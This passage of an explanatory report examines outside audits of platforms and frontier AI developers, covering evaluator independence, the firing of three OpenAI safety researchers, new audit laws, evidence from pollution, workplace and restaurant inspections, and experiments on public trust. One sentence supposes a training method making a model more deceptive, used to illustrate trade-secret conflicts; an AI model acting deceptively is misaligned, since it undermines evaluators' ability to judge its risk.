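The proposed remedies would make the evaluations worse, though. Employees will say less when they are being watched, and so will evaluators when they are asking about a colleague of the person watching. A ban on working for two companies would also quickly exhaust the supply of evaluators in a field with only a few hundred specialists, and it would make developers' practices harder to compare.

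No contract wording can completely separate trade secrets from safety findings. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If a new training method made a model both more capable and more deceptive, for example, an evaluator couldn't explain the deception properly without describing the method, which the company would have a legitimate reason to keep secret. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but in a case like this nobody outside could tell whether it had done so. A neutral party who could read the full text, such as a regulator, would be a better judge than the company or the evaluator.

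### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

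The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to keep an evaluator properly informed. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the rules and the messages. But the firings could make evaluations less informative whoever is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who aren't sure which conversations with evaluators are safe will probably talk to them less. In their open letter, the evaluators ask for candid talks with staff and for protection from retaliation, but that protection would cover only the evaluators.

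### Are the evaluators independent?

Some critics distrust the evaluators as well as the companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share donors, board members and former employers with one another and with the AI industry. For example, Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

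Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds gaps in the AEF-1 standard. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It also can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. A job offer during an evaluation is the most worrying of these, because evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of people, and the companies can pay far more.

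These ties give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that evaluators have been lenient. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence against the strongest version of the leniency charge. Still, the gaps in the employment rules would be easy to close, and an evaluator with nothing to hide would lose little. OpenAI's rules for its pilot do cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods".

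### Duties that are on their way

So far, frontier AI companies have had few legal duties to give outside evaluators access. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have outside evaluations, at least if they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and Chinese developers had not signed.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. It calls on developers to set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators check whether those controls work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter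 rules, but the objection is sound. The DSA's vague terms caused similar problems.

In December Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors should check.

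Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits by law. Its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law's rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. Developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year, which gives the auditor something definite to check.

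Two other states are working on rules for who may conduct the audits. California has passed laws to develop standards for auditors and create a state register, and will prohibit unregistered people from offering or conducting AI audits. Depending on how the state defines an audit, that ban could protect customers from unqualified firms or hinder academics who test products uninvited. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

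The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people, and cites New York City's hiring law as an example of a system whose scope is too narrow. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law has yet produced evidence about outcomes. Researchers have until 2028 to record how often and how quickly the companies fix the faults that outsiders report. Without that baseline, it will be hard to tell whether the compulsory audits in Illinois made a difference.

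## What do experiments in other industries show about audits?

Regulators of factories, workplaces and restaurants oversee thousands of sites, and some have chosen at random which sites to inspect or which auditor to send. Researchers can then estimate how much difference an audit made. This is rarely possible for platforms and AI systems. Illinois, for example, will have only a handful of companies to compare when its compulsory AI audits begin.

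### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The most informative experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have needed a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme has safeguards on paper. For example, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can take away a dishonest auditor's certificate.

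In practice, hardly anyone believed the reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for a pollution audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings instead of taking them.

Working with the regulator, the researchers changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random, for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

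1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors who came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

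The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

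The new rules therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. Under the old rules, auditors had often reported figures just below the limit, which made a plant look legal without looking suspiciously clean. For particulates (soot and dust), 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. These firms reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

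Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution by a fifth and still be far over the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, a change that could easily be due to chance.

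The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, mainly to water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues have a good explanation for the pattern, which is that the regulator rarely threatened severe penalties for small violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to spend money on filters just because its auditor had started reporting accurately.

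The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. One clue is that reported pollution jumped at the plants with the new rules when accuracy pay began. There is also tentative evidence that repeat readings had their own effect, because audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if a college had recently re-checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent figures, and if plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win clients. The plants under the old rules also had audits, so the experiment compares good audits with bad ones and doesn't show what would have happened without audits.

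### Payment, familiarity and training

The four changes in Gujarat were made together, so that experiment can't show how much it matters who pays the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) provides partial evidence from nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 factories that supply international companies. A large auditing firm checked whether each factory followed its customer's code of conduct on working conditions, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

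Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the customer did. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included somebody who had audited the factory before. Better-trained teams recorded more violations, about one more when their best-trained member had taken seven more courses. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than mixed or all-female ones.

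These figures compare audits of the same factory at different times, so fixed differences between factories can't explain them. But the payment arrangements weren't random, and nobody repeated the inspections to count the true number of violations, so a lower count could mean a lenient auditor or a better factory.

The effect of payment looks small next to the 80% fall in false passes in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, and a clothing brand that pays for an audit may not want bad news about its supplier either. Still, the contrast is a reason not to expect Gujarat's results from a new payment rule alone. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems across industries, cites the Gujarat experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common fund pays them. That is accurate but incomplete, because the experiment also included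 random assignment and repeat readings.

Other research in their review supports changing who chooses the auditor and who checks the auditor's work. Car owners tend to abandon emissions testing stations that fail their cars. Stations with more opportunities to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that should fail. Accounting firms that the US audit oversight board can inspect do better audits than firms it can't, which suggests that auditors, too, are more careful when someone may check their work.

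The evidence on changing auditors regularly is more mixed. A new auditor notices things that a familiar one has stopped seeing, but has to learn how the company works. Raji and colleagues note that an auditor could take a long time to understand a large platform's data on housing advertisements. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such complicated clients for more than a year. That seems sensible for platforms and AI developers, provided that someone other than the company assigns the auditor. Under the DSA, the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and even unpaid AI evaluators depend on the developer for access.

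Enron, Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX show how badly independence can fail. Enron, an energy company, paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many people think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. These cases can't show how often conflicts of interest lead to bad audits, because lenient audits don't make the news when the client has nothing to hide.

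### Random workplace inspections

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have selected but didn't. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and there was some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

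The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or drove firms out of business. But their estimate of the effect on sales was imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained why the team had counted injuries from insurance claims rather than employers' logs. Inspectors often make employers keep better logs, so recorded injuries can rise even as a workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency fined a few large plants for poor record-keeping, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Similarly, an AI developer that reports more incidents after an audit may have a more dangerous product or just better records.

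These were government inspections. The employer didn't hire the inspector, couldn't choose a more lenient one and had to obey the law the inspector enforced. The study is therefore good evidence for public inspection, but much weaker evidence about audits that a company commissions.

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose dangerous workplaces for inspection by lottery. This study was much larger, with 13,251 workplaces, but its main result was weaker. According to the funder, Arnold Ventures, selection for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

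That figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and later visited some that had not been selected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%. It also calculates that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most.

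Voluntary programmes tend to attract workplaces that are already safer. Members of one run by the US safety agency have injury rates far below their industry's average. But as Levine told Congress, a workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in, so the comparison can't show that membership made anyone safer.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998, Los Angeles County started giving restaurants a card with a hygiene grade to display in the window. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

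Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that restaurant grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than they would have with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. The hospital figures were essential to the argument because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more generous.

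Those figures were the weakest part. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used many more years of data and found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Illness then fell across the region. The original method showed the same apparent benefit in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

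Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same issue. They stood by their finding of a decline in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that it wasn't statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak seems a more likely explanation for a regional decline.

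The re-analysis doesn't prove that the cards had no effect on illness. In an earlier working paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader explain that a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, so better-designed tests could miss even a large benefit.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue figures, but without the hospital result it is harder to rule out that inspectors simply became more generous. The rise in positive opinions between the first two rounds of DSA audits is ambiguous in the same way. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, also criticises how grading works in practice. Raji and colleagues summarise the problems: grades are inflated and inconsistent, and grading takes inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

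By then, the original finding had influenced a lot of policy. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grades since its publication. Officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

### How much applies to platforms and AI?

Auditors in Gujarat compared each reading with a fixed number, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre of air. Many of the DSA's duties have no such number, so if two auditors disagree about whether a setting is "easily accessible", a second inspection won't show which was too lenient. Gujarat's method would work best for the few rules that already have a number, such as the 10% limit on variance in Meta's housing ads. Vague rules also lead food inspectors to disagree. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of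 the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made food inspectors more accurate and consistent, so regulators of platforms could try both.

Measurement is harder to compare across industries. An engineering college can put its own instrument in a chimney, whereas an AI auditor usually depends on answers from the company's servers, which a dishonest company can alter. Physical inspections can be manipulated too. A plant can run its filters only on the day of an announced visit, and patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. Software is easier to check in one respect, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, while smoke varies from hour to hour. A second team can then repeat the first team's tests on the same system. Repeat tests of AI could be more precise than the ones in Gujarat,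 as long as the copy matches what customers use.

Gujarat's auditors returned three times a year to plants that changed slowly. In California, the benefits of a single inspection seem to have lasted for years, perhaps because an employer that has put a guard on a machine usually leaves it there. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, and a fault fixed in one model can reappear in the next. Changes to a company's procedures, such as a rule that staff must test every model before using it internally, are more likely to last than fixes to a single model.

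The comparison is weakest on penalties. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator cut off utilities at about one in ten of the plants. By January 2026, the European Commission had fined one platform under the DSA, and most outside evaluation of frontier AI was still voluntary. In Gujarat, plants slightly over the limit hardly responded to honest audits, so making audits more honest would probably do little by itself about ordinary faults at a company that expects no penalty. Bad publicity can sometimes replace a fine, as it may have for facial analysis, but the Gujarat experiment didn't test that.

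The small number of frontier AI companies is the biggest obstacle to repeating these experiments. A study of 13,251 workplaces couldn't quite establish a 3% reduction in injuries, so a study of six or seven AI developers could not detect an effect that small. Researchers would have to randomise something more numerous than companies.

The first round of DSA audits covered 1,305 duties at 19 services. A second firm could re-check a random fifth of them, or 261, and count how many the first auditors had wrongly passed. New York City could choose by lottery which employers to inspect for hiring software, then see whether those employers published more bias audits than the rest. These experiments could show whether auditors report accurately and whether inspections make employers comply, but they wouldn't measure harm to users or job applicants.

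## Do outside audits make the public trust a system more?

Diners in Los Angeles seem to have spent more at restaurants that displayed good hygiene grades. Almost all the evidence on platforms and AI systems comes from surveys, and many of them miss important distinctions. People may want outside audits but not trust a product more after hearing that it has had one. They may also trust every audited product more, good or bad, in which case audits reassure them without helping them choose.

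### Do people want outside audits?

Most Americans say they want powerful AI to be overseen. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults through the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated how important it is that the most capable AI systems be "monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity". On a ten-point scale, 48% chose 10 and 78% chose 6 or higher. However, the wording makes it easy to agree, because few people would object to a *responsible* entity and the question doesn't mention the possible drawbacks of oversight.

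The survey then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, but it could equally mean that respondents distrusted every option. Of those who named an arrangement, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. This is a little surprising, because 72% of respondents had rated US leadership in AI at 6 or higher.

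People who cared more about monitoring tended to favor industry less. With age, sex, income and views on competition with China held constant, each extra point on the monitoring question was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms.

But operating an AI system is a different job from auditing one, and someone could sensibly want a company to do the first and outsiders to do the second. The polling company Gallup asked about testing directly in 2025. It found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to run safety tests before AI systems come out, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. (Respondents could evidently pick more than one.)

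Surveys by advocacy groups also put independent experts near the top but differ on whether government or technology companies rank higher. In Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025), 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to govern AI, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. In Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), respondents ranked national regulators above technology companies when asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Both groups want particular policies and wrote their questions with those policies in mind, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the shared preference for independent experts.

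However, "independent" auditors can differ widely. An online experiment in *A consumer perspective of AI certification* (Blösser and Weihrauch, 2023) found that consumers seemed to approve of government certifiers most, then non-profits, then for-profit companies. Large accounting firms, which do most DSA audits, belong to the less popular for-profit group. The experiment measured approval of the certifier rather than trust in the product.

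### What happens when people hear about an audit?

To find out whether an audit changes people's opinions, researchers often use a conjoint experiment. They invent pairs of products and describe each product with a short list of features, such as its price, its accuracy and the type of audit it has had. A computer picks the value of every feature at random. Each participant sees several pairs and chooses one product from each.

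Suppose participants choose products with an outside audit 57% of the time, products audited by their own company 50% of the time, and unaudited products 43% of the time. Cheap products and accurate products are about equally common in each group, so price and accuracy can't explain the difference. An outside audit then raises the rate at which participants choose a product by 14 percentage points compared with no audit, and by 7 compared with a self-audit.

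The method isolates the effect of the audit, but it also ensures that participants notice the audit, whereas a real customer may never learn of it. Participants usually have to pick a product even if they distrust both, so choosing the audited one doesn't show that they would rely on it.

The most direct evidence on AI comes from a survey experiment with 3,002 people, which combined a conjoint task with a test of how information about audits affects opinions. People rewarded firms for having audits and valued outside audits more than self-audits. Only a short conference abstract appears to be public, and it gives no effect sizes, so the size of the reward is unknown. The study is probably *The Influence of Information and Audits on the Public's Perception of AI*, which is listed among the 2025 talks in the *Curriculum Vitae* of Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University.

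Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing partly as a way to build public confidence. They cite research from other industries that found audits "consistently" made companies' claims more credible than self-reporting did. Results for AI certificates and labels have been less consistent.

### Certificates that change little

Most people would encounter an audit as a certificate or label. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier studies of trust labels for AI. One found that labels increased users' trust, and the other, by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, found no evidence that they did. Research on labels for online shops has also been mixed. One group first found no effect on trust and years later found a strong one.

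Wischnewski's team explained its result with the idea of a "trust tipping point". In this view, a label helps most when people are undecided about a product, adds little when they already trust it, and isn't enough when they strongly distrust it. The idea is plausible, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any failed experiment unless they measure trust before showing the label.

Some British focus groups do fit the pattern. Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes discussions that the UK government commissioned with 35 people. "Assurance" here means checking an AI system and telling people the result. Participants didn't need to know about checks to trust the face recognition that unlocks a phone. For self-driving cars, knowing about the checks wasn't enough, and many wanted to see other people use the cars first. If most people react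 this way, audits will build less public trust in the uses of AI that people fear most than in other uses.

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested a much stronger form of evidence than a label. They asked 520 online participants to imagine investing an inheritance. One group had a robo-advisor, a program that invests customers' money, with no further information. A second was told that a reliable agency had certified its robo-advisor's processes as unbiased. A third was told that its robo-advisor was formally verified, meaning that a mathematical proof showed it would always take participants' investment preferences into account. The last group had a certified human adviser.

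A proof of this kind covers every possible customer, whereas even 3,000 clean tests can miss a rare fault. Yet neither the proof nor the certificate noticeably changed how much participants said they trusted the adviser.

However, the median participant entrusted €65,000 to the verified robo-advisor, compared with €50,000 otherwise. If that difference is real, people acted on the proof without reporting more trust, and a survey of trust alone would have missed the effect. But the evidence is weak because the money was imaginary, and Tausch and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically reliable. People also tend to name round sums, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way.

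The stated trust result contrasts with an earlier survey that Tausch and colleagues cite, in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors said that certification was very important to them when looking for a financial adviser. People can sincerely say that they look for certificates and still barely react when they see one.

### Election audits

Election officials have for years used audits to reassure the public. In a working draft, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues (2023) tested with 2,000 Americans how well this works.

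In one experiment, election audits that found a fairly typical number of errors raised confidence only slightly, if at all. All participants read that a Democrat had won a presidential election, and the control group read nothing else. The other three groups also read that an audit had left the outcome unchanged. Two of these groups also read how large a discrepancy the audit had found, which was 0.02% of the total vote for one group and 1% for the other. Participants then rated their confidence that the right candidate had won, that the election was accurate and secure, and that the count reflected what voters intended.

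A conjoint experiment with the same participants varied six features, including the size of the audit, the number of miscounted votes, who did the audit and how the public learned the results. The last two affected confidence more than the number of miscounted votes did, unless that number was exceptionally large.

This is good news for election officials, who can report small mistakes honestly without frightening voters. It is more worrying when companies are audited. If people judge an audit mainly by who did it and how the company announced it, a company could gain more from a respected auditor and a well-written press release than from improving its product.

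The worry is reasonable, but the example of elections probably exaggerates it. The most important finding of an election audit is whether the right candidate won, and voters who know that can sensibly ignore a few miscounted votes. Audits of AI systems rarely have one finding that matters so much more than the others. For example, Buolamwini and Gebru reported that two face services misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women, and no larger result made that error rate unimportant.

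The range of audit results an experiment tests also matters, because varying a feature over a narrow range tends to make it look unimportant. Jaffe and colleagues kept the discrepancies in their presidential scenario realistic, partly to avoid misleading participants about real elections. They tested larger discrepancies in a scenario with an unnamed office, where a candidate had won by 1,000 votes and the audit's count differed by 10, 100 or 500. An experiment on AI audits should include some results bad enough that they ought to lower people's trust.

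### Appeals against Facebook's decisions

Companies can also give users a formal channel by letting them appeal. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether appeals improve people's opinion of automated content moderation, the software that removes posts and suspends accounts. In a large online experiment, participants received an unfavourable moderation decision. Some had one of several ways to appeal, and a baseline group had none.

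No form of appeal made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and participants who could appeal didn't feel more in control.

People's written appeals suggest a reason. They disputed the individual decision, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A successful appeal reverses one decision but does not address these broader objections.

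In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) report a British conjoint experiment in which people chose between systems that use AI to process visas or parking permits. Here, by contrast, an appeals system made people more willing to accept the AI and more likely to call the procedure fair.

The two results can both be right. Horvath's participants compared systems in general, and an appeals process is attractive in case something goes wrong. Vaccaro's participants responded to a decision that had already gone against someone. People may also expect more from a public authority's appeals process than from Facebook's. Surveys of the general public could therefore overstate how much a formal channel will reassure the people who use it.

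Appeals can also fail to change the system behind the decision. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook suspended Native American users such as Lance Brown Eyes under its rule that people must use their real names. Many users appealed individually, but the automated system stayed the same, and the community got Facebook to change its process only by going to the press. In the paper's nine workshops, people from groups that had suffered from moderation asked for representation, better communication and more compassion, all of which go beyond a better appeal form.

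People's view of a process also depends on whether they like its result. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed US Facebook users moderation decisions attributed variously to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. They concluded that it is hard to make any process seem legitimate to people who disagree with the outcome. Users who are sure that a platform is politically biased would probably also doubt the legitimacy of an audit that cleared it.

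These experiments show that a company can add a formal channel without gaining trust. Because they concern users' complaints, they don't show how people would react to an outside audit.

### Does trust follow quality?

A rise in average trust is the wrong measure of success if some audited products are dangerous. What matters is whether an audit widens the gap between people's trust in good products and their trust in bad ones:

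gain in discrimination = (trust in good − trust in bad, with audit) − (trust in good − trust in bad, without audit)

Here is a hypothetical example in which people rate their trust in a safe product and a dangerous one from 0 to 100.

| What people see | Safe product | Dangerous product | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A badge that reads "independently audited" | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
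| An audit result that people understand | 60 | 30 | 45 | 30 |

The badge would rank first in a survey that measured only average trust. The result that people can understand lowers average trust by five points, but only that option would help anyone avoid the dangerous product.

None of the experiments above ran this comparison on a real AI system. The closest evidence suggests that people respond to quality when somebody states it plainly. In Horvath's experiment, high accuracy made people more willing to accept AI and more likely to think the procedure was fair. But the participants read the accuracy in a simple description and had no reason to doubt it, while a real audit report may run to hundreds of pages.

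The robo-advisor study is less encouraging. Participants' ratings of the adviser's trustworthiness changed substantially when they learned, after investing, whether it had succeeded or failed. But one result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. If a good adviser makes money in 60% of years and a poor one in 50%, someone who thinks the two are equally likely should be only about 55% confident of having the good one after a profitable year. So participants seem to have given a lot of weight to one result and almost none to a proof.

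The proof covered only whether the adviser respected customers' preferences. An adviser could always put a cautious customer's money into low-risk investments and still choose poor ones, so anyone who cared mainly about profit had good reason to pay more attention to the result than to the proof.

### Real companies and real audits

None of these studies measured public trust in a real platform or AI company before and after an audit, though such a study may exist. The experiments on trust use invented products, hypothetical elections or imagined decisions. The Instacart case offers only the company's own impression of how shoppers felt.

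National polls can't show whether audits increase trust. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* reports that 31% of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly in May 2025, up from 21% in 2023. Nothing links this rise to audits. People also gained two years of experience with AI products over that period, and the question covers every kind of business.

A poll like this would also miss most effects of a single audit. Gallup surveyed 3,007 people, and two surveys of that size can reliably detect a change of about 3.3 percentage points or more in a figure near 31%. If only one American in ten heard about an audit, trust among those people would have to change by 33 points to move the overall figure that much.

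Comparing people who have heard of an audit with people who haven't would need fewer respondents, but people who follow news about AI audits probably had stronger opinions about AI companies to begin with. A platform could avoid this problem by showing a plain summary of its latest audit to a random sample of users, then asking them and a similar group who weren't shown it how much they rely on the service a month later. It could also compare what the two groups did, such as whether they changed their privacy settings or closed their accounts. For the result to be credible, outsiders would have to write the summary and publish the findings. Companies and evaluators have already argued over who controls publication.

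### What people think an audit covers

In the British focus groups, most participants said that knowing an AI product was certified would be enough for them to trust it. They wanted the certifier to be independent and expert, but had little interest in the details of what it had checked. Relying on certification this way is sensible when people have so many products to make decisions about each day, but it works badly when the certificate covers much less than they assume.

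The padlock symbol on websites shows that the connection is encrypted, but participants in research by Thinks Insight & Strategy mentioned it as a sign that someone has checked a service and that it is safe to use. Encryption protects a customer's card number on its way to the shop, but a fraudulent shop can have a padlock too.

Accountants call this mismatch an expectation gap. It seems to be wide for AI, because people's fears and auditors' tests often concern different things. Focus group participants worried about job losses, the loss of human contact and criminals spreading misinformation, but AI assurance covers none of these. They also worried about physical and psychological harm, which audits can address. Most were unaware that AI might be biased, and struggled to see how software could treat job applicants unfairly.

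But many of the best-known outside audits measure bias. New York City's law doesn't require auditors to examine whether hiring software is good at picking employees, though a job applicant who reads that an employer's software has passed an independent audit might reasonably conclude that it is. Similarly, YouTube's auditor, EY, gave no assurance on what the algorithm recommends, but someone who hears that the platform has had its yearly audit under EU law might assume that EY checked this.

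Companies have little reason to correct these impressions. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a study of algorithm auditors, warns that without clear standards, claims that an AI system "has been audited" are hard to verify and might even make bias and harm worse. A customer who would have checked an unfamiliar product's answers may stop doing so once it has an audit badge.

One remedy is to give people more information. Fischer and colleagues showed 16 people who work with or study AI a label displaying a model's accuracy and resource use, based on the EU's energy labels. One participant called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Fischer and colleagues recommend interactive labels that let readers choose how much detail to see. These could help a business choose between two models, but would probably do less for the wider public if the focus groups are right that most people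 don't want the details.

Narrowing the claim on the badge itself seems more promising. "Tested for sex and race bias, March 2026" is only slightly longer than "independently audited" and is much harder to mistake for a promise that the product is safe. Before using a badge, a certifier could also show it to a few hundred people and ask what they think the auditor checked. If most name something the auditor never looked at, the certifier would need to change the wording or widen the audit.
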